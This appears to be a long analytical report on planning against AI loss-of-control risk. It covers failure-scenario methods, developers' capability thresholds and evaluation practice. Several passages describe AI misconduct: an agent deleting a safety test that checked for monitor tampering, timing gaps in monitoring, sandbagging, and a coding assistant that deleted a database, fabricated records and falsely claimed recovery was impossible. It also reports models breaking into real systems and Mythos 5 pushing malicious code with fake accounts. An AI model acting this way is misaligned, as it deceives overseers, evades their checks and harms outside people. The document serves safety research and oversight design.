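| Agent runs commands | They go beyond the task | The agent understands the task more broadly than the engineer meant it | Allow only the commands the task needs |

A planner can now write a full story in which the engineer asks the agent to speed up the tests that every new model must pass before staff may use it. The agent deletes a slow test that looks redundant and explains why. A colleague finds the explanation sensible and approves the change. The monitor flags the session, but its report arrives after the change has taken effect. The next model tampers with its monitoring, and the deleted test was the only one that checked for this.

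The agent in this story need not be hostile, and the company can test each step in it. The company can plant a similar change to see whether the reviewer catches it, time the alert, and check whether anyone would notice that the test was missing. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitoring system takes about 30 minutes to review an interaction after it ends. An agent acting every ten seconds could take 180 further actions in that time. If the monitor waited for the end of an eight-hour session, a harmful step in the first minute would go unreviewed for almost eight and a half hours. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require that overseers be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. Where they cannot, the company has to slow the agent down or hold back its output.

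Carlucci and colleagues began with seven control actions in this simple model, found 22 ways in which these could be unsafe, and ended up with about 250 scenarios, which they grouped into 35 types. They did not rank the scenarios, because ranking would require the company's own records of incidents, alerts and reviews. Without a ranking, a company would not know which scenarios to address first.

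### Ranking scenarios and limiting access

Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by severity. Below "bounded" and "strict" losses of control, they place "deviation", which covers events that do limited harm and are easy to contain, such as an agent buying groceries without asking. They cap deviation at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, which is the $1 billion threshold the US government used in 2011 to define a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Of their 12 concrete scenarios, eight were bounded losses and four ended in human extinction. Because none was a deviation, they concluded that writers on the subject generally use "loss of control" for something much worse.

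The degrees help separate emergencies from nuisances, but they rest on a crude measurement. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for a scenario's severity and its persistence, so their ratings can't distinguish a terrible but brief disaster from a milder one that lasts for years. One of their bounded losses is an email assistant that gradually makes Americans more anxious. They assumed it gave an extra 1% of adults an anxiety disorder, and put the medical costs at $6.32 billion a year. The deleted safety test would cost almost nothing on the day and so would count as a deviation, although it could matter far more in the end. Stix and colleagues recognise that control can be lost gradually and that some deviations may be early warnings. A planner should therefore also rate a scenario by where it could lead if nobody noticed.

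Their playbook is more helpful on what to do about a scenario. It proposes adjusting a system's affordances, its permissions and its deployment context, meaning where the system works and what job it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a very different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues count AI research as high-stakes, along with military uses and critical infrastructure such as the power grid, so the coding agent would need strict limits from the start. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

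Permissions set what a system may do with its affordances. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts, not publish them. Stix and colleagues apply this distinction to an assistant that manages a user's email. They remove its general internet access because it doesn't need that access to answer messages. It doesn't need permission to delete messages either, because it can archive them instead, which the user can undo. If it has to know when the user is free, it can see a calendar that shows only busy and free times.

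The coding agent can have similar limits. It needs to run the safety tests but doesn't need to be able to delete them. The company could keep the tests in a separate repository that the agent can read but not change, and have the testing team approve every edit. This would prevent the deleted-test scenario even if no one knew why the agent might delete the test. The STPA table is still useful because it shows how such a limit could fail, for instance if the agent kept an old login. If the agent's job is to improve the tests, however, it needs to be able to edit them, and the company has to decide whether the time saved is worth the risk.

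### Asking what would be visible beforehand

A scenario is more useful if it includes the signs that would show it was beginning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, borrows a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches. An analyst first lists indicators, which are things an adversary might do before an attack. An indication is evidence that one of them is happening. Choosing the indicators in advance makes it easier to agree on how to respond to each one.

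The report proposes seven indicators for AI. The last column of the table applies them to the coding agent.

| Indicator | Meaning | Possible sign in the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate | Its stated reasons do not match its edits |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people who are easy to influence | It sends risky changes to the least careful reviewer |
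| Deception | Creating false beliefs | It reports success on a test it never ran |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | It edits a shutdown script |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access beyond what its operators allow | It makes unusual permission requests or network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | It makes code pass by weakening the tests |
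| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour during use | It follows safety rules less often than it did months ago |

In the story of the deleted test, the deletion is a poor warning sign because the harm has begun by then. A request for permission to edit the safety tests would come earlier. A planner who writes down any warning sign next to each step can see how much warning to expect and which steps would give none.

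Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 is normal operation, and at level 1 the signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 a consistent pattern across several deployments. For level 4, they list widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrections no longer work.

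The scale is hard to apply to one of the report's own cases. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, although its user had told it not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident, this belongs at level 2. But it also has three of the four features of level 4, because it involved concealment, real harm and, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, three indicators. A company that adopts the scale has to decide beforehand whether one feature is enough to raise the level or all four are needed. It should also be careful about treating a period without incidents as evidence of safety, since some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

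### Organisational causes

All seven indicators describe the behaviour of an AI system. A company that watched only for these would miss a growing backlog of alerts, or a manager who keeps granting exceptions. Such problems are also missing from scenarios that start from a single misaligned model and assume the company around it works as intended.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for causes of this kind with a second engineering method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. STPA identifies unsafe instructions, while this method traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause a failure even when nobody has made a clear mistake. The researchers describe four ways a coding agent's safeguards might fail like this.

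The most worrying scenario is that all the safeguards weaken together. Staff grant the agent exceptions so that work can continue, and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the number of changes to review keeps growing. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so the safeguards stop being independent. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one harmful change in ten. One harmful change in a thousand gets past all three if their misses are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same changes.

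A gap can also open suddenly when the company replaces the model, because the new model may be more capable from the first day while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Another problem builds up over months as the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation. Reviewers, and later the agent itself, use these to judge what normal code looks like, so any bias the agent has becomes part of the standard. The last problem arises in review, because the agent supplies an explanation with its code. A reviewer who reads it tends to check whether the code matches the explanation, not whether the change is a good idea. This is how the deleted test got through, and Carlucci and colleagues think it affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones.

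Public documents reveal some organisational gaps. Developers describe the mechanisms that enforce access rules, but not who keeps the rules up to date. The documents name an officer who can let staff use a model before its audit is complete, but no one with the authority to pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues' 35 scenario types also include several in which people have the right information and still do nothing. An employee may know the safe course but expect to suffer for taking it, or assume that another team is dealing with the problem. After many harmless alerts, staff may stop taking alerts seriously.

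A planner can turn these causes into things to measure, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the access rules. It is unknown whether the causes are at work in any particular company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, although their second method is designed for observing what people actually do. That method also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, so it can supplement scenarios about a scheming model but not replace them.

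### Risks that no list contains

Any list of failure scenarios will be incomplete. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended for a reason nobody foresaw. When users asked some of OpenAI's early language models about a certain string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare in training that they had never learned to use it. This was harmless, but no workshop would have predicted it. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system was free of such faults.

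Other omissions come from choices made at the start of the analysis. Mylius applied the same method as Carlucci and colleagues to similar agents but got different results. Mylius listed six losses, including stolen secrets, lost productivity and legal trouble, but not the loss of human control itself, which is central for Carlucci and colleagues. Analysts work backwards from the losses, so they are unlikely to find scenarios for a loss they did not name. They also have to draw a boundary around the system. Mylius left out everything before deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues stopped at the edge of the company. Harm can fall outside both boundaries, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

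Using AI to write the scenarios may add a blind spot. Mylius thinks AI could make the analysis cheaper, and Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft their 250 scenarios and a separate instance of the model group them. They checked the drafts, but caution that using AI this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider. If the model under study wrote the scenarios about itself, it would be influencing its own evaluation, which is one of the hazards on Carlucci and colleagues' list.

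Planners can get a rough idea of how much they have missed by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, and software engineers have used the technique to estimate undiscovered bugs. Suppose one team finds 40 types of scenario and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all there are to find:

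30 ÷ 0.5 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 scenarios, which leaves an estimated ten or so still to find. If the teams think alike, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also doesn't cover scenarios that neither team could have imagined.

For failures nobody foresaw, the most useful part of STPA is probably the list of hazards, because a safeguard can respond to a dangerous state without anyone knowing its cause. Carlucci and colleagues write their requirements in layers. The company should prevent each hazard, detect and correct it if it occurs, and be able to recover from any harm it causes. If the coding agent is changing training code faster than people can follow, the company can slow it down first and find out why afterwards. It can also restore a deleted test from a copy the agent cannot reach, whether the cause was a scheming model, a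 tired reviewer or a fault nobody had thought of.

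## Setting the thresholds that trigger action

A failure scenario can show a developer which abilities to watch, but the developer still has to decide how much of an ability is too much. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. Staff need to be able to measure that level, or they will argue about whether a model has reached it. The threshold also has to be low enough that models reach it before they become dangerous, with enough time left to finish the safeguards. Finally, the developer has to specify what it will do when a model crosses the threshold, because otherwise crossing it changes nothing.

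These requirements conflict. The easiest thing to measure is often something that has already happened, such as a jump in the speed of a company's research. Abilities that appear long before the danger leave plenty of time to act, but they are harmless in themselves, so an expensive response is hard to justify.

Loss of control is especially hard to measure because one of the relevant abilities is hiding, and a model that can hide from a monitor may also be able to hide from a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. If OpenAI cannot get around sandbagging, it plans to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

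OpenAI sets thresholds in that framework only for risks that meet five criteria. The harm must have a plausible path, and the AI ability that could cause it must be measurable. The harm must also be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Finally, it must be impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. AI self-improvement meets these criteria. The abilities to act alone for long periods, self-copy and undermine safeguards do not yet meet them, so OpenAI studies these abilities without setting thresholds. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses nearly the same criteria and leaves harms that unfold gradually to other processes. Neither company, therefore, is likely to have a threshold for the slow loss of oversight that worries Carlucci and colleagues.

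### The thresholds in force

Five developers have published thresholds related to loss of control. OpenAI has two sets, one in its Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025, and one in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 28, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Meta added loss of control to its framework in the second version, which is the current one. xAI set its limit in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025.

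| Developer | Level | What puts a model there | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Tier 2 | It roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | No action specific to the tier; the remaining risk must be acceptable |
| | Tier 3 | It beats the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control | The same |
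| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High self-improvement | It helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| | Critical self-improvement | It is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
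| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | It understands its setting and can get round basic oversight, so that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control | Regular risk assessments, and more safeguards if needed |
| | Research acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A safety case and stronger security |
| | Research automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | A safety case and exceptional security |
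| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on the risk |
| | Automated research | It could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, with outside review |
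| Meta | High | Its deployment could substantially contribute to people losing the ability to evaluate or monitor AI | Deploy only with proven safeguards |
| | Critical | Its continued development could do so, or its deployment would uniquely enable this and nothing could reduce the risk | Continue only if the risk is acceptable |
| xAI | Dishonesty limit | It lies at least half the time on a benchmark called MASK | Do not deploy |

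OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Tier 1 covers models that can do multi-step tasks, though not as well as experts, and that deceive people only in narrow tests that prompt them to. Each tier combines skill with stealth, so some models are hard to place. For example, a model that outperforms every expert but is bad at evading monitors has the skill of tier 3 and the stealth of tier 1. Scoring the two separately would be more useful, because skill requires tighter limits on access and stealth requires better monitoring.

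The Preparedness Framework is firmer, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. The High level for self-improvement is a good example of an early trigger. By the time a model reaches it, the large investments in safety and security that the Critical level will require have to be well under way, although OpenAI does not think a model at the High level is out of control. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing Critical threshold to classify the company's new model, Astra.

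The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addressed misalignment through levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. The company called these levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, it replaced them with a single "tracked capability level", a new category for harm that is significant but not severe. The new level has a decision rule, but the rule applies only to external release and high-risk internal use, so a model can reach the level and stay in training.

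Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires the rate of progress to double, meaning two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

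The action attached to this threshold is less firm. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Google DeepMind similarly stresses that the whole field must adopt the highest level of security it recommends.

Meta starts from the controls that people have now. It asks whether a model could help cause people to lose the ability to judge a system's safety before deployment or to monitor it afterwards. This avoids having to guess what an uncontrolled system would do, but it makes the result depend partly on Meta. In one of its scenarios, new abilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them, which could happen because the model is very capable or because the testing team is too small. Oddly, Meta promises measures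 to prevent theft of model weights and tampering with them at the High level, but at the Critical level it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

### When a developer cannot rule it out

In tests for dangerous abilities, a model that fails the easy version of a task after a serious effort to help it succeed probably cannot do the hard version. Success at the easy version is much weaker evidence that it can do the hard one. OpenAI treats any one result as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more of it.

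For this reason, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. OpenAI's governance framework describes this as something the company has done "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a promise to do it every time. Google DeepMind's definition of its stealth level also treats uncertainty as a reason to act.

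Meta designs its first round of tests to rule out high risk. In cybersecurity, for example, it gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower, and the model doesn't need the harder, more expensive tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and will not deploy it until those tests are finished.

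OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused some work. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before acting, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

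Astra was a true alarm, but one case can't show how many false alarms to expect. False alarms are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and it would pay that extra cost even if a model were harmless.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company tests 100 models over several years and five are dangerous. If it acts whenever it cannot rule out danger, it catches all five but also acts on 20 safe models. If it acts only on positive proof of danger, it catches three dangerous models and acts on one safe one. Each time it acts, security and delay cost it $10 million.

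| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Cost of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless danger is ruled out | 5 of 5 | 20 | $250 million |
| Act only on proof | 3 of 5 | 1 | $40 million |

The cautious rule costs $210 million more and catches two more dangerous models. Even though four out of five of its alarms are false, it is worth the extra cost if catching each of those models averts more than $105 million in expected harm. That amount is small compared with the harms these frameworks address.

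The harder problem is that the rule stops distinguishing between models as they improve. Once models pass all the easy tests, the company can no longer rule out that they have crossed the threshold. Every new model then counts as having crossed it, even one that differs little from a model already in safe use. A company that adopts the rule therefore has to keep building harder tests, or it will end up treating every model as an emergency or quietly dropping the rule.

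### Safety margins and test intervals

A model can also cross a threshold between two tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six. Between tests, the ability grows by a factor of:

2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and the company takes no action for six months. To be sure of catching the model before it becomes dangerous, the company must set the trigger at about 35% of the dangerous level (1 ÷ 2.8).

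This assumes the test is exact. If the model's true ability could be one and a half times what the test shows, the trigger has to fall by the same factor, to about 24%. If that ability might also double every three months, it could quadruple between tests, and the trigger falls further, to 17%. And if the safeguards take another three months to finish after the alarm, the company has to allow for nine months' growth, which lowers the trigger to about 8%.

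The last column of the table applies these percentages to the length of the tasks a model can complete, a measure of ability for which doubling makes sense. It assumes that the danger begins at tasks that take a person 320 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

| Assumptions | Total margin | Trigger | Task length at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months, exact | 1.7-fold | 59% | 190 hours |
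| Tests every six months, exact | 2.8-fold | 35% | 113 hours |
| Tests every six months, true ability up to 1.5 times the result | 4.2-fold | 24% | 75 hours |
| The same, and ability may double every three months | 6-fold | 17% | 53 hours |
| The same, and safeguards take three more months | 12-fold | 8% | 27 hours |

Wide margins bring the false alarms back. With the trigger at 8%, if the test is accurate and the ability doubles every four months as expected, a model crosses the trigger about 14 months before it becomes dangerous. The next test may be up to six months away, so the alarm comes between eight and 14 months ahead, although the safeguards need only three. A developer could sensibly attach an easy action to such an early trigger, such as starting to build the safeguards, and keep the more demanding actions for a second trigger closer to the danger.

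Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds, but it doesn't publish the size of its safety buffer. The only fixed point for a full assessment is before a new model's first external release. After each round of post-training, the company runs lighter checks to see whether the later version has changed enough to need another full assessment.

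Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a fixed sixfold buffer, the same size as the margin in the fourth row of the table. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and replaced it with informal forecasts of how further research would affect each model's results. Immature science is a reason to distrust any particular number, but a margin is still needed, and in the example above, greater uncertainty calls for a larger one.

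In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six months' worth of improvements made after the initial training. A large increase in the computing power and efficiency behind a model could still require an earlier assessment. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. A longer interval can be better if the extra time makes the tests accurate enough. In the example, a six-month test that could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 allows the same trigger as a three-month test that could be wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the longer interval is better if the extra time reduces the error by more than that. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal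 use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

### Vague words

These calculations all require a measurable danger level, which most published thresholds don't provide. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on progress "substantially accelerating", and Meta's depends on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Two careful people could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed either threshold.

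In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI maintained in August that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were only at the High level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. One break-in is weak evidence that a model meets the first criterion. Whether it meets the second is more debatable, because that depends on which attacks count as new and which targets count as well defended. The interpretation of these terms affects whether OpenAI must halt, since the framework requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has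 specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has drawn similar criticism. A May 2026 essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" or says how many months "several" is. It also argues that the threshold comes too late. At five times the normal speed, 35 months of ordinary progress could accumulate in seven months, before anyone declared the line crossed. The essay contrasts this with Anthropic's twofold threshold.

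The criticism of the fivefold measure is fair, but OpenAI has an alternative test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which it intends as an early indicator. A model could meet that test much sooner, but OpenAI gives no way to measure it. The comparison with Anthropic also leaves out what happens once a model meets each threshold. OpenAI must halt development at its later threshold, at least on paper, while Anthropic's earlier threshold requires more security work, monitoring and review.

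Developers reply that precise tests soon become outdated. Anthropic found that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be triggered far below the level that mattered, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Meta argues that the outcomes it wants to prevent are a more stable basis for thresholds than the capabilities of any one model, though it may still add or remove outcomes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes this for leaving a great deal to the company's internal judgment.

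These replies justify changing the tests but not leaving the threshold vague. A developer could publish tests for its next model only, state which results would cross the threshold, and replace both the tests and those results for the model after that.

### Proxies that measure something else

xAI's limit has the opposite fault. It is a number that anyone can check, but it measures the wrong thing. MASK tests whether a model will say something it does not believe when a prompt puts it under pressure to lie. Honesty matters for control, since overseers rely on what a model reports. But a model could lie rarely and still be able to escape its sandbox, and one that lies constantly may be too weak to do any harm. The limit is also generous, because a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

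The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a better threshold. OpenAI would halt when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR's method and judged by an independent body. This threshold is clear and would probably give earlier warning, but it is still a proxy. A model might manage long programming projects but lack the judgment to direct research, or it might greatly speed up research by doing millions of short tasks without reaching the threshold. Building and checking test tasks that take skilled people months would also be slow and expensive.

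OpenAI accepts that its routine tests measure proxies, so it uses them mainly to rule a capability out. When they can't, it brings in experts and runs more expensive studies. For automated research, developers can partly avoid proxies by measuring how fast their own research progresses. Google DeepMind reasons that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what its models can do. But developers can't easily tell how much of a speedup comes from the models, because progress also depends on staff, computing power and luck. And by the time the records show a clear acceleration, it has been going on for a while.

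### Thresholds that move

The most damaging charge is that companies redraw their thresholds as their models approach them, and several revisions support it. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not by itself require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, since the February 2026 rewrite.

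The companies have given reasons for most of these changes. Anthropic decided that self-copying, at the level it had first chosen, was not dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. It said the July revision addressed a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because everything else is getting harder. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, and it admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Not all of the changes loosen the rules. Google DeepMind's new stealth level has a decision rule where the old ones had none, and OpenAI presented its planned revision as going beyond the existing framework.

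When a developer revises a threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from its commitment, since it could publish reasons in either case. A change made before anyone has tested the next model deserves more trust than one made after the results are in. The developer could also judge each new model under both the old wording and the new, and publish both results. If they agree, the revision made no difference for that model. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer has to defend the change as it applies to that model.

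## Testing for warning signs during development

A threshold is useful only if tests can show that a model is getting close to it. Tests for loss of control have to measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A model that could break out of its sandbox but never tries may be safe to use, while one that keeps trying and failing is a warning sign, because a more capable successor may succeed.

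### Capabilities and tendencies

To measure a capability, testers give the model a hard task, good tools and several attempts, and see how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Counting steps lets testers see when a model is approaching success. A success rate of three in ten is more worrying than it sounds, because a model that can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once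 (1 − 0.7^10).

Testers can measure a model's tendency to break rules by giving it an ordinary job, leaving a forbidden shortcut open and counting how often the model takes it. UK AISI did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It set the model cybersecurity challenges in which another AI system simulated the whole environment, so that no action could reach a real target. It also turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra took unsanctioned action more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

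A single success is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but a tendency is harder to measure because how often it appears depends on the setting. A model that behaves well in one job may behave badly in another.

### Tests at each stage

During training, developers can test saved versions of the model and inspect the training itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers monitoring of training tasks and data, including attempts to defeat that monitoring. It separately assesses abilities that would help a model hide a problem, such as keeping secrets.

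Results for one version of a model go out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May 2026. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because with ten attempts per version the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%. The first completions of the second network are better evidence of progress.

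Anthropic added a 24-hour review focused on alignment before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A company can run thousands of short tests in parallel in 24 hours, but it can't finish a 30-hour job, so Anthropic had trouble testing long jobs on a network during the review.

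Outsiders may also test the model before release. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was doing badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the model was unlikely to have done this, but that the review caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions from METR, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Outside testers need such answers because they cannot see how the developer trained the model.

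### Turning failures into tests

Evaluations failed to catch the misbehaviour of OpenAI's long-running model. They were suited to models that stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but the new model often kept looking for a way round. After pausing the model, OpenAI used these failures to build adversarial tests, which are designed to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI argues that such tests should match real use in the mix and length of jobs. They also have to judge a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the result is not. The company found that when a model improved on the tests, it also behaved more safely in real use, though it gives no figures.

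OpenAI's new safeguards missed some supposedly low-severity actions on replay. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. Planners should probably rate such near misses by what they would have done, because the next one may not time out.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model but objected that the repairs mostly caught attempted misbehavior and did little to make the model less inclined to attempt it. OpenAI did train the model to remember its instructions, and says this kept it aligned for longer. But its replay results show only that the safeguards caught more attempts, not that the model made fewer. Tests should count both attempts and catches. If catches rise while attempts stay level, the monitor has improved but the model's tendency to misbehave hasn't changed, and the developer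 will depend more on that monitor as its models improve.

Anthropic used the same method in September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic traced this partly to never having tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted limits. It then built such a test, in which Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic also built tests from other companies' incidents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Developers can test for each other's failures in this way if the company that had the failure publishes enough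 detail.

These tests lose value if the developer trains the model on them, because the model may learn to pass the test without losing the tendency it measures. Anthropic partly guarded against this by keeping one test out of training. That test measured biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and adding more alignment training reduced the bias on this test too. But a company with only a handful of incidents has little material to divide between training and testing, and every test of this kind comes after at least one real failure.

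### The UK test of July 2026

AISI had a failure of its own on July 28, 2026, while testing how well models could attack computer systems. The test was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's report as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

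Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 Mythos 5 runs in total, which gives a rate of 21% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 36%). The rate for the other models combined was about 1%, or one in 79 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).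 AISI had designed the test to measure the model's capabilities and learned by accident about its tendency to behave this way. It acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but The Record quotes it as saying that the extent and severity were more than it had anticipated.

During the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it had honestly misunderstood, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50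 turns in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

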